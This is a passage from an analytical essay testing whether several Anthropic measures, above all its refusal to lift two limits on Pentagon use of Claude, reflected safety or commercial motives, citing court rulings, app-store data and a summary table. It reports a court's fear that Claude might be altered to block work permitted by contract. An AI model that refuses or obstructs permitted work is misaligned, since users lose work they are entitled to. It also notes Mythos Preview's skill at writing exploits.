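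The refusal also attracted customers. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude rose to the top of the App Store the day after the ban. OpenAI had just announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and some ChatGPT users urged others to cancel. According to Fortune (2026), Claude's active free users had increased by more than 60 percent since the start of the year, daily sign-ups had quadrupled, and paid subscriptions had more than doubled.

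Some of that growth came before the ban. Claude rose from 131st on the US App Store at the end of January to the top 20 for much of February, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026). Still, Anthropic reported record sign-ups as the dispute grew. It also released a feature that made it easier to switch to Claude from other chatbots, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. Taking advantage of the attention doesn't show that Anthropic refused in order to get it.

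New users are worth more than their own subscriptions. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they recommend Claude at work, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). But replacing $150 million a year would take 625,000 extra subscribers at $20 a month.

The cost test is harder to apply when a safety measure also improves a company's reputation. Suppose Anthropic's leaders expected the refusal to cost $150 million and bring no new customers. Refusing would then show that they valued the two limits at $150 million or more. If they expected $100 million from new customers, it would show only that they valued the limits at $50 million or more. If they expected $200 million, a company that cared nothing about surveillance or weapons would have refused too. The public surge in downloads doesn't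 settle which case applies, because that depends on what the leaders forecast, and their forecast isn't public.

Anthropic probably didn't expect to profit. Few companies would count on a presidential ban to attract customers, and the finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost billions. The persistence test also favors a safety motive, because Anthropic still refused to remove the two limits after it had lost contracts and customers had begun to hesitate. By then, however, giving in would have embarrassed the company in front of its new users, so keeping the limits also had some commercial value.

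Anthropic's limits covered two uses and left the rest of the military's work open, which fits the harms it said it wanted to prevent. They are therefore consistent with its earlier work with the defense sector, which critics cite to argue that it was hardly an opponent of military AI. The refusal may have had little effect on what the Pentagon can do, since OpenAI signed a deal at once, but that doesn't show why Anthropic refused.

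The appeals court also didn't need to settle Anthropic's motive when it upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label in September, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does. They found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract.

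The tests apply to the government's motives too. In August, a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, in a separate case about a parallel label. In the appeals case, 17 former national security officials argued that Hegseth had announced the label four days before he made the formal finding meant to justify it. MeriTalk reports that they called "conclusion first and justification later" the "hallmark of pretext". This timing argument is fairly strong, because officials conducting an honest review should finish it before they announce the result.

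On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, based on three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On November 18, the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### How far the public evidence goes

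The companies gave both safety and business reasons for hiding reasoning, limiting distillation and training on chats. Because they admitted the business reasons, it is unfair to call the safety reason a pretext without further evidence. But a company can easily name both reasons without revealing which one it would have acted on alone.

Outside evidence went furthest on Mythos Preview and the Pentagon dispute. Independent tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits, and the canceled contract shows that Anthropic's limits on military use had a price. Neither fact reveals what Anthropic expected to gain, so the most useful missing evidence differs from case to case:

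| Measure | Most informative test so far | Evidence that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Fit: monitoring doesn't require hiding the text from users | Rules on which outside researchers can read it |
| Mythos Preview restriction | Cost: Anthropic delayed sales of a new model | The conditions set in April for a wider release |
| Limits on distillation | Fit: the copied abilities were those that sell | Refusal rates of the copied models |
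| Training on chats | Fit: one setting covered both purposes | The share of data that went to safety systems |
| Limits on military use | Persistence: Anthropic kept them after losing business | Forecasts made before the refusal |

The case for a safety motive is strongest for the limits on military use and weakest for training on chats, where nothing public shows that Anthropic gave up any income for safety. The Mythos restriction is closer to the military limits, since the danger was real and the delay was probably expensive. For hidden reasoning and distillation, the companies had both safety and competitive reasons to make much the same decision, so even a complete record of what they did might not be enough to tell the two motives apart. It would take a document showing what they would have done with only one of those reasons.
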